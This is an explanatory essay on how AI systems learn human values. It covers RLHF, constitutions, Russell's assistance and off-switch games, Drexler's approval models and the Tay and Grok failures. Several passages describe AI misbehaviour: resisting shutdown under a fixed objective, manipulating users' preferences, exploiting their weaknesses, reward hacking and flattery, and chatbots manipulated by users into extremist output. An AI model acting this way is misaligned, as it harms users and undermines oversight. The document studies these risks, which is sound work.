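# Should AI learn human values from the people it talks to or from collected human opinion?

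## What it means for an AI to learn values, and from whom

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can learn what people care about, so that programmers do not have to write every rule of good conduct in advance. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act in line with human wishes and moral standards. Learning values avoids the problem of writing all the rules, but it raises the problem of whom the system should learn from.

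An AI system can learn values from two broad sources. One is direct interaction, in which the system learns from the choices, corrections, ratings and conversation of the people it serves. The other is aggregated opinion, in which developers combine the views of many people into one body of data or one verdict, regardless of who the current user is. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, draw on both at different stages of their development, and users can rarely tell which one shaped a given answer.

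### Values, preferences and norms

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. A value is a belief about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, such as honesty or safety. A norm is a shared expectation about what people should or should not do in a given situation. For example, the mother of a fifteen-year-old boy values his safety, and tonight she would prefer reading his messages to lying awake. Her friends may also share a norm that parents ask before they look at a teenager's phone. All three can apply to her at once, even though they conflict.

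The research literature uses "preference" and "values" inconsistently. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers on training language models with human feedback. They found "preference" used to mean usefulness, taste in style and principles of behaviour. "Values" meant intrinsic worth in some papers and acceptable social behaviour, which is closer to a norm, in others. The confusion matters in practice because a user who tolerates a chatbot's irritating tone may care a great deal if it acts against her values.

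In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the DeepMind philosopher Gabriel (2020) distinguished six things that an AI system could follow. Suppose the mother asks a chatbot how to read her son's messages. Her instruction is to give her the steps. Her intention may be to find out whether someone is threatening him. Her revealed preference, the one her behaviour shows, could be to check his phone every night. Her informed preference is what she would want if she reasoned well and knew all the facts, which might include that he would stop confiding in her. Her interest is whatever is objectively good for her. Values concern what the system morally ought to do by the standards of a person or a society, and here her son's interests count too.

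Gabriel adds that, whether or not moral facts exist, developers can in practice only align a system with somebody's beliefs about value. They therefore have to choose whose beliefs to use. Gabriel also warns that people's existing choices cannot settle what is right, since people can be mistaken.

### Where human judgment enters a language model

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict very large amounts of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the people who wrote it were arguing, selling something or documenting software, and few meant to teach a machine right from wrong. Developers also exercise judgment when they curate the text, choosing what to include and what to leave out. OpenAI reports filtering its text for quality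 and safety, and people can disagree about what counts as either.

Developers next train the model on pairs of a request and a good reply, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People write some of the replies and other AI models generate the rest. This step seems to have a substantial effect on a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked small open models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion at many points during training, and used another model to classify each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed. They trained the same starting models on two datasets separately: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic task instructions and replies. After training on WildChat, one Llama model's probability of giving a neutral reply on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within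 the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, that probability rose by 0.01, while the probability of a supportive reply rose by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues think the model likely became more even-handed because GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers in WildChat, often gave noncommittal replies. The users wrote only the questions, so data from real conversations does not necessarily carry the values of the people who had them.

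After the examples, developers usually ask for comparisons. Kirk and colleagues set out the standard recipe:

1. The model produces several answers to the same prompt.
2. Annotators, people whom developers pay to judge a model's answers, choose the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that annotators chose.
4. They train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point.

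The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the usual mathematics the reward model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance. The last step trains the model to maximise its average score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point.

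How much a model learns about values from comparisons depends on the answers annotators are given to compare. Bhatia and colleagues applied three preference-training methods to a widely used dataset and concluded that the models' stances changed little, because the chosen and rejected answers mostly took the same side. One method still raised supportive answers on climate change by 0.27. When they built a dataset in which the two answers differed in values, preference training could reshape a model's stance, and the result varied with the method. The experiments leave out pretraining, so they cannot show how much of a stance the model already had.

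Some developers also write a constitution, a list of principles they use to train or judge a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the training after pretraining as aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, counted over 35,000 tokens in the document. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses it directly in training, both to create synthetic data and to rank responses. A text by a few authors can therefore replace some of the thousands of individual comparisons that would otherwise be needed, but Anthropic still uses crowd workers for what it calls "preference selection".

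Developers collect users' reactions after a model is released. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model explains that chats may enter training when a user presses a feedback button, such as thumbs up or down, or otherwise allows it. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* adds conversations that the company has flagged for breaking its usage policy, which users don't deliberately contribute. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records a move to using personal data for training unless the user objects, and OpenAI may likewise train on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out. If the mother gives an answer a thumbs up, her rating is combined with everyone else's and may change a later model very slightly for all users, but it won't tailor the model to her.

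Some chatbots have a memory. They keep notes on a user from earlier conversations and add them to the text the model reads when that user returns. If the mother once explained that her family keeps no secrets, the next answer can take that into account. Memory does not change the trained model or the answers other people get.

### Whose judgment, and in what form

Discussions of value learning often fail to distinguish whose data an AI learns from and what form that data takes. The data can come from the current user or from many people. It can be behaviour (what people do), ratings (how they score something put before them), stated opinion (what they answer when asked) or argued text (opinions with reasons attached). A single user can state an opinion or argue for it at length, as well as reveal values through behaviour. Developers can also gather the behaviour of millions of people, not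 only their opinions. Kirk and colleagues describe projects that took their training signal from Reddit and Stack Overflow, whose users became raters without knowing it.

| Point of entry | Who supplies the judgment | Usual form | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Writers of web pages, books and code; staff who filter | Argued text, stated opinion, traces of behaviour | Many people |
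| Example answers | Hired writers, other AI models | Behaviour to imitate | Many people, or a few |
| Comparisons | Annotators | Ratings | Many people, pooled |
| Written principles | Usually the developer's staff | Stated opinion, argued text | A few people, applied to all users |
| Ratings after release | Users | Ratings, conversation | Many people, pooled |
| Memory | One user | Stated opinion, behaviour | The current user |

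Only memory keeps one person's judgment linked to that person. The distinctions also help explain what went wrong when a system fails. If a chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings starts flattering users, the cause may be that it learned from its users. The cause may equally be the rating, which reflects how an answer feels in the moment. In that case, a panel of strangers giving the same kind of rating could produce the same flattery.

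Annotators fall between the people a model talks to and collected human opinion. Like users, they deal with the model directly, reading its answers, choosing between them and sometimes rewriting them. But they aren't trying to solve a problem of their own, they follow guidelines the developer wrote, and their judgments are pooled. In some projects, they also have to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

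The pool of people who guide or evaluate a model has often been small. In most of the papers Kirk and colleagues reviewed, it had fewer than 100 people. Twenty people supplied 80% of the feedback in a 2022 project by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, and five supplied half of it in a 2021 project by Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI. The typical worker was American, English-speaking, between 25 and 34 and had a Master's degree. These figures are several years old, but newer ones are hard to find. The passage on crowd workers in Anthropic's 2026 system card lists their tasks but not their number or countries. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue that such gaps matter because people's social position shapes what they notice and approve of.

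Pooling can also make a minority's view rarer in the model's answers than it was among the annotators. Suppose seven annotators in ten prefer an answer telling the mother to ask her son first, and three prefer one telling her to go ahead. The reward model that fits this best scores the first answer 0.85 points higher. The gap would be the same if all ten annotators had found the choice close, so it doesn't show that they disagreed. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer and is trained as far as the formula allows, it gives the majority's answer 70% of the time with β at 1 and 84% with β at 0.5. With β at 0.1, the minority's answer practically disappears.

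That result comes from arithmetic on an idealised model, but experiments with other training methods have had similar results. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and mixed the groups' answers in eleven proportions. All five training sequences they tried produced models that favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data, at least on questions the training had covered. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the mixture. The models were small and the questions multiple-choice, so the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is unknown.

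### May a parent read a teenager's messages without asking?

The mother's question is a good test because it is an ordinary question, reasonable people disagree about it, and a second person has a stake in the answer. The following thought experiment describes the answer each source might lead to.

A system that learned from the mother would probably say yes, because she asked for help, has checked the phone before, and would rate a useful reply highly. If the son were the user and the system learned from him instead, it would probably say no. Gabriel points out that people have preferences about how others behave, and a system that simply satisfies those preferences can restrict other people's freedom.

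Annotators would see two drafts. I can't predict their choice with much confidence, but they would probably prefer a calm reply that weighs safety against trust and recommends talking first over a blunt yes or no, partly because it reads better. Few people between 25 and 34 have a teenager at home, and many remember being teenagers themselves.

Web text contains conflicting answers from frightened parents on forums, furious sixteen-year-olds, charities warning about predators, lawyers and novelists. People who are content with their family's arrangement rarely write about it. A model that has only been pretrained would tend to continue whichever conversation the wording of the question resembled.

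A public vote would give one verdict and the percentage who supported it. The result would depend heavily on the wording, since "without asking" and "if she fears he is in danger" could produce different majorities. If only adults could vote, the people whose messages are at stake would have no say.

### Three questions for the evidence

One question is which source is safer and more accurate. The safer source may not be the more accurate one. A system could predict the mother's wishes perfectly and still help her do something that harms her son, while a cautious public verdict could protect him but misjudge what this family needs. Accuracy also has to be measured against a standard, and the mother's considered view is a different standard from her community's norm.

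Another question is how to decide what counts as average and what counts as extreme. An average view is the result of applying a stated rule, such as taking the mean or the majority, to many people's views, and different rules can give different results. "Extreme" is even less precise, since it can mean far from the average, rejected by every group, or in breach of a fixed limit. Secretly tracking a seventeen-year-old's every conversation might be extreme in one of these senses but not another. Gabriel asks whether training data should leave out the behaviour of people who are manifestly unethical or unreasonable, which only works if someone has the authority to identify them. González Barman and colleagues cite the philosopher Heather Douglas for the view that a balanced position may exclude sexist or racist ones, which settles some cases but doesn't help with the mother's.

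The remaining question is whether people can state their values. Asking annotators to compare answers rests partly on the assumption that they cannot. Kirk and colleagues call this logic "I know it when I see it", meaning that a person can recognise a good answer without being able to write one or explain the choice. Votes and written principles rely on people being able to state what they value. But the mother might sincerely say in a survey that teenagers deserve privacy and still pick up her teenager's phone that night.

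## Two proposals: learn from the person served, or from the record of human opinion

The mother who defends teenagers' privacy in a survey and then picks up her son's phone gives an AI system conflicting evidence about what she values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that the system learn mainly from what she does. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Eric Drexler proposes that it learn first from what people in general have written, filmed and said about conduct like hers. Both men wrote before ChatGPT existed and had far more powerful systems in mind, but developers of today's chatbots face the same choice.

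### Russell's three principles

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. If they leave something out, the machine still pursues the objective as given. King Midas similarly got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food and his daughter. A machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

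In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes three principles instead, which Quanta Magazine reports in a profile of his work. In paraphrase:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine doesn't know what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about what they prefer.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean how desirable a person finds anything, from a pizza to the survival of humanity. He avoids the word "values" because it suggests a moral code that designers install.

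The second principle is meant to keep the machine safe, and *Quanta* illustrates it with a model called the off-switch game. Robbie, a robot, can book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, so booking looks better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. But Robbie can ask Harriet first, and she will refuse if she would dislike the room. If every value in the range is equally likely, asking is worth 18 on average, because her refusals remove all the losses. If Robbie were certain what she wanted, it would gain nothing by asking.

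This only works if people judge well, because the machine defers to them on the assumption that they know best. If Harriet gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, however much is at stake, the value of asking falls to 18 − 26*e*. Once she is wrong more than about 31% of the time, Robbie does better to book without asking.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned these ideas into mathematics. Russell was one of the authors. Researchers now often call their model an assistance game. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these elements:

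- *S*, the set of states the world can be in
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human and the robot
- *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the set of possible preferences, one of which, θ, is the human's
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive
- *P*₀(*s*₀, θ), the probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know
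- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count

Only the human sees θ. In each round both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot does well only if the human does, so it has a reason to find out what θ is. It learns her tastes without adopting them, so a robot that learns she wants coffee in the morning tries to get her coffee but doesn't want any itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can do as well as possible even if the robot keeps track only of the current state and its current belief about θ.

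An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, has a machine watch a person and work out what goal would explain her behaviour. It assumes she acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, she has a reason to teach the machine, even at some loss to herself. In the paper's example, an office needs paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, in any mix, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

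Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own turn is worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The researchers also tested teaching in a simulation where a robot first watched a route across a grid and then had to find its own way. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, routes designed to teach worked better on every measure than routes that collected the most reward. The teachers were computer programs, so the result shows that teaching helps but not how well real people would teach.

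### Inferring a preference from choices

The robot needs a rule that connects choices to preferences. A common one treats people as "noisily expert", meaning they usually pick what they value more but sometimes slip. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(utility), where utility is how much the person values the option. With two options, this gives the same curve that reward models use for annotators' comparisons.

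Suppose a chatbot offers the mother two kinds of help, a script for talking to her son and a guide to reading his messages. It considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either she values the script at 1 and the guide at 0, or the reverse. The one-point difference gives her a 73% chance of choosing the option she prefers and a 27% chance of choosing the other. She chooses the script. The probability that she prefers it rises from 0.50 to

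(0.50 × 0.73) / (0.50 × 0.73 + 0.50 × 0.27) = 0.73

After she chooses the script a second time, the same calculation starting from 0.73 gives 0.88. If she then chose the guide, the figure would drop back to 0.73.

All these choices come from one person, unlike the comparisons behind a reward model, and the result applies only to her. The designer also has to decide how reliable her choices are and multiply the utilities by a number λ to reflect that. The machine learns nothing from her choices when λ is 0, while a single choice raises its confidence from 0.50 to 0.99 when λ is 5. In the grid simulation, the robot did best with an intermediate λ.

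The rule treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes aren't. Suppose the mother opens the guide at two in the morning because she is frightened, and regrets it at breakfast. After five such nights, the machine assigns a 99% probability to her preferring the guide.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what a person values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the problem extends beyond bad nights. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her good sense, habits and biases. An observer can see only her policy π = *p*(*R*), which is what she does in each situation. The machine has to infer both *p* and *R* from π.

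Any reward function will fit, given a suitable planner. In particular, every planner *p* has an opposite, −*p*, which treats each goal as *p* would treat the reverse of that goal. Two reversals cancel out:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

So a mother who sensibly protects her son behaves exactly like a mother who wants him harmed but always chooses the action least likely to harm him. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the machine knows what she would do in every situation.

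The earlier rise to 0.88 in the probability that the mother prefers the script depended entirely on assuming that she chooses sensibly. Suppose instead that four hypotheses are equally likely: she prefers the script or the guide, and she chooses sensibly or perversely. After she picks the script twice, "sensible and prefers the script" and "perverse and prefers the guide" each have a probability of 0.44, and the other two have 0.06 each. The total probability that she prefers the script is then 0.50, the same as before she chose.

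The perverse explanation is barely more complicated than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward function, and the perverse pair adds only two minus signs. Some useless explanations are probably shorter than either, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. A realistic explanation has to include her biases in detail, for example how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate.

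In a less far-fetched example they give, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and decides to call. She may want to win his money and believe that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are even better than hers. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites.

Chatbot developers don't need to worry much about the perverse mother, because assuming that people mostly pursue what they want is enough to rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the project is hopeless, but they argue that someone has to supply this assumption. They call it "normative" because it concerns what counts as sensible behaviour, which observation alone can't establish. The assumption also doesn't settle difficult cases, such as whether the mother opened the guide in a panic or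 after careful thought.

Later work made assistance games more practical without removing this difficulty. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve the games, and the method no longer assumes that the human is rational. The machine still needs a model of how the person's choices depart from her aims.

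### Mistaking irrationality for value

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video service to show what the mistake could cost. Each day the system picks one of 1,000 videos and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Five features of a video concern the user's tastes, such as its story, and five exploit weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The probability that she finishes it is

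exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and her tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the tricks she falls for. Only her tastes count towards her benefit, which is 10 − 100Δ_R². Doing something else with her time counts as 0.

| System | Videos finished | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows tastes and weaknesses, maximises finished videos | about 77% | about −2.4 |
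| Knows both, picks the video closest to her tastes | about 46% | about +3 |

The results are averages over 150 simulated users. As systems that began with less knowledge learned more, their results moved towards those in the first row. One that initially knew only people's tastes served them relatively well, then got worse as it discovered their weaknesses.

The researchers chose the formulas, so the figures illustrate how the harm could arise but don't measure its size on a real service. Russell could also object that the system's goal should be the user's benefit, not finished videos. But his machine can't observe that benefit directly, and if it treats a finished video as a sign of enjoyment, it will recommend much the same things. Gorman and Armstrong cite a real experiment in which people clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for.

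Asking people what they want isn't a complete solution either, since people often don't state their real preferences. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system needs some examples that humans have already interpreted. For instance, humans might tell it that a red-faced man shouting insults is probably angry.

Russell accepts much of this. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he distinguished what people do from what they prefer, giving the example that people keep burning fossil fuels even though nobody wants an uninhabitable planet. He told Quanta Magazine that irrational behaviour could make true preferences very hard to reconstruct, and that preferences also change.

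### Many people with different preferences

The 2016 game has only one human player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it could be extended to groups with competing aims, but the mother's question already involves two people.

In Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell answers the complaint that humanity has no single set of values for a machine to learn by saying that nobody he knows in the field believes there is one. A machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences, billions of them if necessary. If it then maximised the sum of everyone's utilities, it would act on the preferences of whoever its decision affected. When those people disagree, the decision-maker has to make a trade-off, whether it is a machine, a company or the United Nations.

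That is a good answer to the charge that Russell wants to install his own values. It helps less with the mother's case. If reading the messages is worth +3 to her and −5 to her son, the total is negative, which counts against reading them. But her choices reveal only how she ranks her own options and don't put her gains and his losses on a common scale. Her son isn't part of the conversation, so Russell's method has to estimate his preferences from evidence about other teenagers, whom the machine isn't serving.

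Robert Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours interview, summarised the book's discussion of the problems with the alternatives. If each person has a loyal machine, people who care least about others benefit most. If machines weigh everyone's welfare equally, they may leave to help the world's poorest people, so few customers would buy one. Russell doesn't claim to have solved this. He told Quanta Magazine that his gut feeling was that programmers could give harmful wishes less weight. Deciding which wishes are harmful requires a standard that doesn't come from the user.

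### Drexler's approval models

Drexler proposes to build such a standard from the record of human opinion. His approval model would predict whether people would approve of an action or outcome. He wants to train it on sources including news, history, fiction, advice columns, sitcoms, films, social media, court records and moral philosophy. He quotes Russell's own observation that nearly everything people have written describes someone doing something and someone else's opinion of it.

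The first argument for this is breadth. Drexler thinks explicit rules and direct instructions are inadequate when avoiding bad behaviour requires a broad understanding of what people care about. The mother will never teach her chatbot not to frighten her son by impersonating a police officer, because the idea wouldn't occur to her. Fiction and court records describe many such tricks, along with people's reactions to them. To cover stranger cases, Drexler suggests inviting the public to "fool the AI" with difficult examples and training the model on its mistakes.

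He also argues that developers can build the model before they build anything that acts on its own, since the model only predicts approval. Predicting what will happen is a separate task, so the model can be used to evaluate an action's intended consequences but not to detect consequences that nobody foresaw. If a calm conversation unexpectedly drives the boy out of the house, the model will have predicted approval of the conversation.

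Another argument is that a system with no prior knowledge has to learn everything from each user, including things almost everyone agrees on. Drexler wants the approval model to supply sensible defaults and to help the system interpret what a user approves of when the system meets an unfamiliar situation.

The approval model would also help the system decide when to ask. Drexler expects a flawed model to be better at predicting whether people will care about something than what they will think of it. The system should consult a person when the model predicts concern but is uncertain about approval. Reordering the mother's shopping list would worry almost nobody, so the system can go ahead. Reading the son's messages would worry many people, and they would disagree about whether it was acceptable, so the system should ask. In the off-switch game, Robbie has a reason to ask whenever it is unsure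 because asking has no downside, whereas Drexler's rule takes into account that people's attention is limited.

Consulting the mother wouldn't bring in her son's view, though, and Drexler doesn't say who should give the advice when the user and the person affected are different people. He expects approval to be fairly easy to define for self-driving cars but possibly intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. He also says a model for wide use has to account for people's differing preferences and their disapproval of one another's preferences, but he gives no method for combining them.

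His report contains no experiment on approval models. Researchers later tried part of the idea with Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced judgments of everyday conduct. Large language models also learn patterns of approval from their training text, though no one designed them to.

Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies to the record too, because writing is also behaviour. People boast, joke and pretend to be better than they are, so a machine has to make assumptions about how their words relate to their beliefs. Text still has an advantage over silent choices, because people can write about which of their actions were mistakes. A parent might write, for example, that she regrets reading her daughter's diary. That is close to the interpreted example that Gorman and Armstrong think a system needs.

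### Which source leads and which corrects

Russell and Drexler both want AI to learn from both sources. Russell told 80,000 Hours that machines could build a "general prior about human preferences" from books, then refine it by interacting with an individual and learning, for instance, that she is a vegan. Drexler cites the assistance game by name and presents approval models as a complement to it. They disagree about how far each source should be able to overrule the other.

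In the mother's case, suppose the record suggests that 90% of parents in her position would prefer the script to the guide. The machine then starts with a probability of 0.90 that she prefers the script. Under the choice rule used earlier, that probability falls to 0.77 if she picks the guide once, 0.55 if she picks it twice, and 0.31 if she picks it three times. If the figure in the record were 99%, she would need to pick the guide five times to bring the probability below one half. The more agreement there is in the record, the more choices a person with unusual preferences has to make before the machine's estimate reflects them.

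Drexler also wants models of disapproval to suggest constraints on what a system does, some of them hard. Unlike a prior, which a user can outweigh by making enough choices, a hard constraint holds no matter what she chooses.

An AI should follow a person's own choices when the outcome affects only that person. A vegan who asks for a recipe should get a vegan one, even though most people eat meat. Reading someone else's messages affects that other person too, so the same rule doesn't apply. If the mother asks 50 times for the guide to reading her son's messages, the AI can be very sure she wants it and still have no evidence about whether her son has a fair complaint.

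### Can a fixed record prevent manipulation?

A chatbot that learns from the mother can also influence her. If it describes online predators vividly enough, she may choose the guide, and the chatbot will count her choice as evidence that she already wanted it. It can't influence what an old advice column says, so a record of opinion looks safer.

Gorman and Armstrong cite earlier research showing that systems that learn their objective while pursuing it can have an incentive to manipulate what they learn. Russell believes something similar happened with video recommendations, because people with strong opinions are easier to predict. The evidence Quanta Magazine describes includes a researcher's report that YouTube offered her increasingly extreme videos, which is worrying but doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. Later experiments on chatbots test manipulation more directly.

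In theory, the assistance game removes the incentive. The human's preferences θ are fixed before play starts, so a machine gains nothing by talking her into something else. Real preferences change, however, and a machine has to consider that a new one might be genuine. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this can go wrong. Suppose that serving the mother's existing preferences is worth 10. The machine could instead persuade her to want something very easy to provide, which is worth 200 if the new wish is truly hers and 9 if it isn't. Even if the machine thinks there is only a 1% chance that the wish is genuine, persuading her has an expected value of

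0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.9

The machine therefore has an incentive to change the mother's preferences. Russell suggests that machines should also learn how people are willing to have their preferences changed. The mother might welcome new facts and resent scare stories. But the machine would have to learn this from her behaviour too, which raises the same difficulties.

A fixed record would stop the chatbot from altering the standard it is judged by, but it wouldn't protect the mother, who is still talking to it. Drexler makes this point himself in a discussion of AI advisers. Suppose talking to her son would be worth 10, but there is only a 40% chance that she will take the advice. Checking his phone would be worth 6, with a 90% chance. An adviser that aims for results multiplies each value by its probability, gets 4 and 5.4, and recommends the phone. It also gains from exaggerating whatever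 makes her more likely to comply. Drexler would have the adviser compare the value of each plan if she follows it, 10 against 6, so that it gains nothing by pressuring her. He warns that competition may still favour the more seductive adviser.

A standard that never changes can also have faults that a system learns to exploit. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an AI system learned to score highly by crashing round in circles without finishing the course. A system that tries thousands of plans against an approval model could find a plan that people would hate but the model rates highly.

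In practice, developers update the record. Drexler wants deployed systems to pool what they learn from users' responses, and developers already train models on text that other models wrote. Each new collection may therefore include opinions that earlier systems helped to form. This influence is slower than in a conversation and spread across many people, but it reaches everyone who uses the next model.

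Refusing to update the record is also a problem, because moral opinion changes. Russell told 80,000 Hours that in the eighteenth-century books he reads with his children, explorers who land on an unknown island shoot the first animal they see. In nineteenth-century books they sometimes do, and by the twentieth century shooting it no longer seems the obvious thing to do.

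## Chatbots shaped by their own users: Tay, Grok and ChatGPT

Russell and Drexler argued mainly from theory. Three chatbots that failed in public provide some practical evidence: Microsoft's Tay in 2016, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in 2025. Users influenced each chatbot in a different way, and ChatGPT is the only one where there is good reason to think their reactions changed the model itself. The three failures are therefore not all clear warnings against letting a machine learn from whoever talks to it.

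### Tay and Xiaoice

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as a chatbot that wrote like a young American woman. The company's pitch, quoted in Fortune (2016), was "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Within hours Tay was praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

Only some of Tay's language came from Twitter users. According to Microsoft, as Hobson reports, its main source was public data that the team had anonymised, cleaned and filtered, and staff including improvisational comedians helped write its material. Microsoft then let strangers add to this curated collection, apparently with much weaker checks.

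The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Peter Lee, who wrote its apology, admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but Fortune (2016) noted that he didn't explain what the oversight was, so outsiders have had to guess how Tay used what people told it. Many of the offensive tweets came from users who typed "repeat after me" followed by the words they wanted. The flyingpenguin commentary *Repeat After Me* argues that this feature was a scripted rule left over from an older chatbot library, in which case Tay had learned nothing from those users. The claim is unconfirmed and doesn't explain all the tweets. For example, when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up, without being told to repeat those words.

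Microsoft already had a similar chatbot, Xiaoice, released in China in 2014. Lee wrote that some 40 million people used it, and it had caused no comparable scandal, so it seemed to show that a chatbot could talk to the public safely. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes the journalist Peter Bright's less encouraging explanation that censors in China delete unacceptable posts and users hold back because they could lose their accounts. If Bright is right, the state was already limiting what people said online before Xiaoice was released.

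Bright offered this only as an intuition, and people also used the two bots differently. Many of Xiaoice's users wrote to it about a broken heart or a lost job, while Tay answered strangers in public, where people provoked it for entertainment. Xiaoice eventually got into trouble too. It went offline in 2017 after a political blunder, and afterwards it avoided politically sensitive questions.

### Grok and the posts it was answering

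On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that a few days earlier Musk had promoted an update that he said would significantly improve Grok's answers. In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI wrote that an update had been active for 16 hours, and that old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including posts with extremist views. The company described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model".

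Before it answers, a chatbot usually reads the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far and the new message. On X, the conversation is a public thread that any number of people may have written. xAI's engineers experimented with Grok's instructions to find the ones responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduces the three they identified: that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and that it should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

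This kind of imitation affects only the thread where it happens, so it would not lead Grok to bring up Hitler in a thread about growing tomatoes. xAI could stop it by changing code, without retraining the model. Training has a wider effect because it changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers in every conversation.

A week later xAI described another way online posts could influence a chatbot. Its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the web. According to an xAI statement quoted in Willison (2025), one search found a viral meme about Grok calling itself MechaHitler. The meme came from a reply by the previous version of Grok, and Grok 4 read it as information about itself.

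| Route | What changes | Who gets different answers | How a developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating on command | Nothing | Whoever sees that reply | Remove the rule |
| Imitation within a thread | The text the model reads | People in that thread | Change the instructions |
| Web search | The text the model reads | Anyone whose question triggers the search | Change the instructions or the search |
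| Memory | Notes about one user | That user | Delete the notes |
| Training on reactions | The model's parameters | Everyone who uses the model | Restore an earlier model or retrain |

xAI had an interest in blaming other people's posts. Musk told a similar story the day after the incident when he wrote, in a post that PolitiFact quoted, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The historian Angus Johnston disagreed. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, he called the explanations "easily falsified" and rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok.

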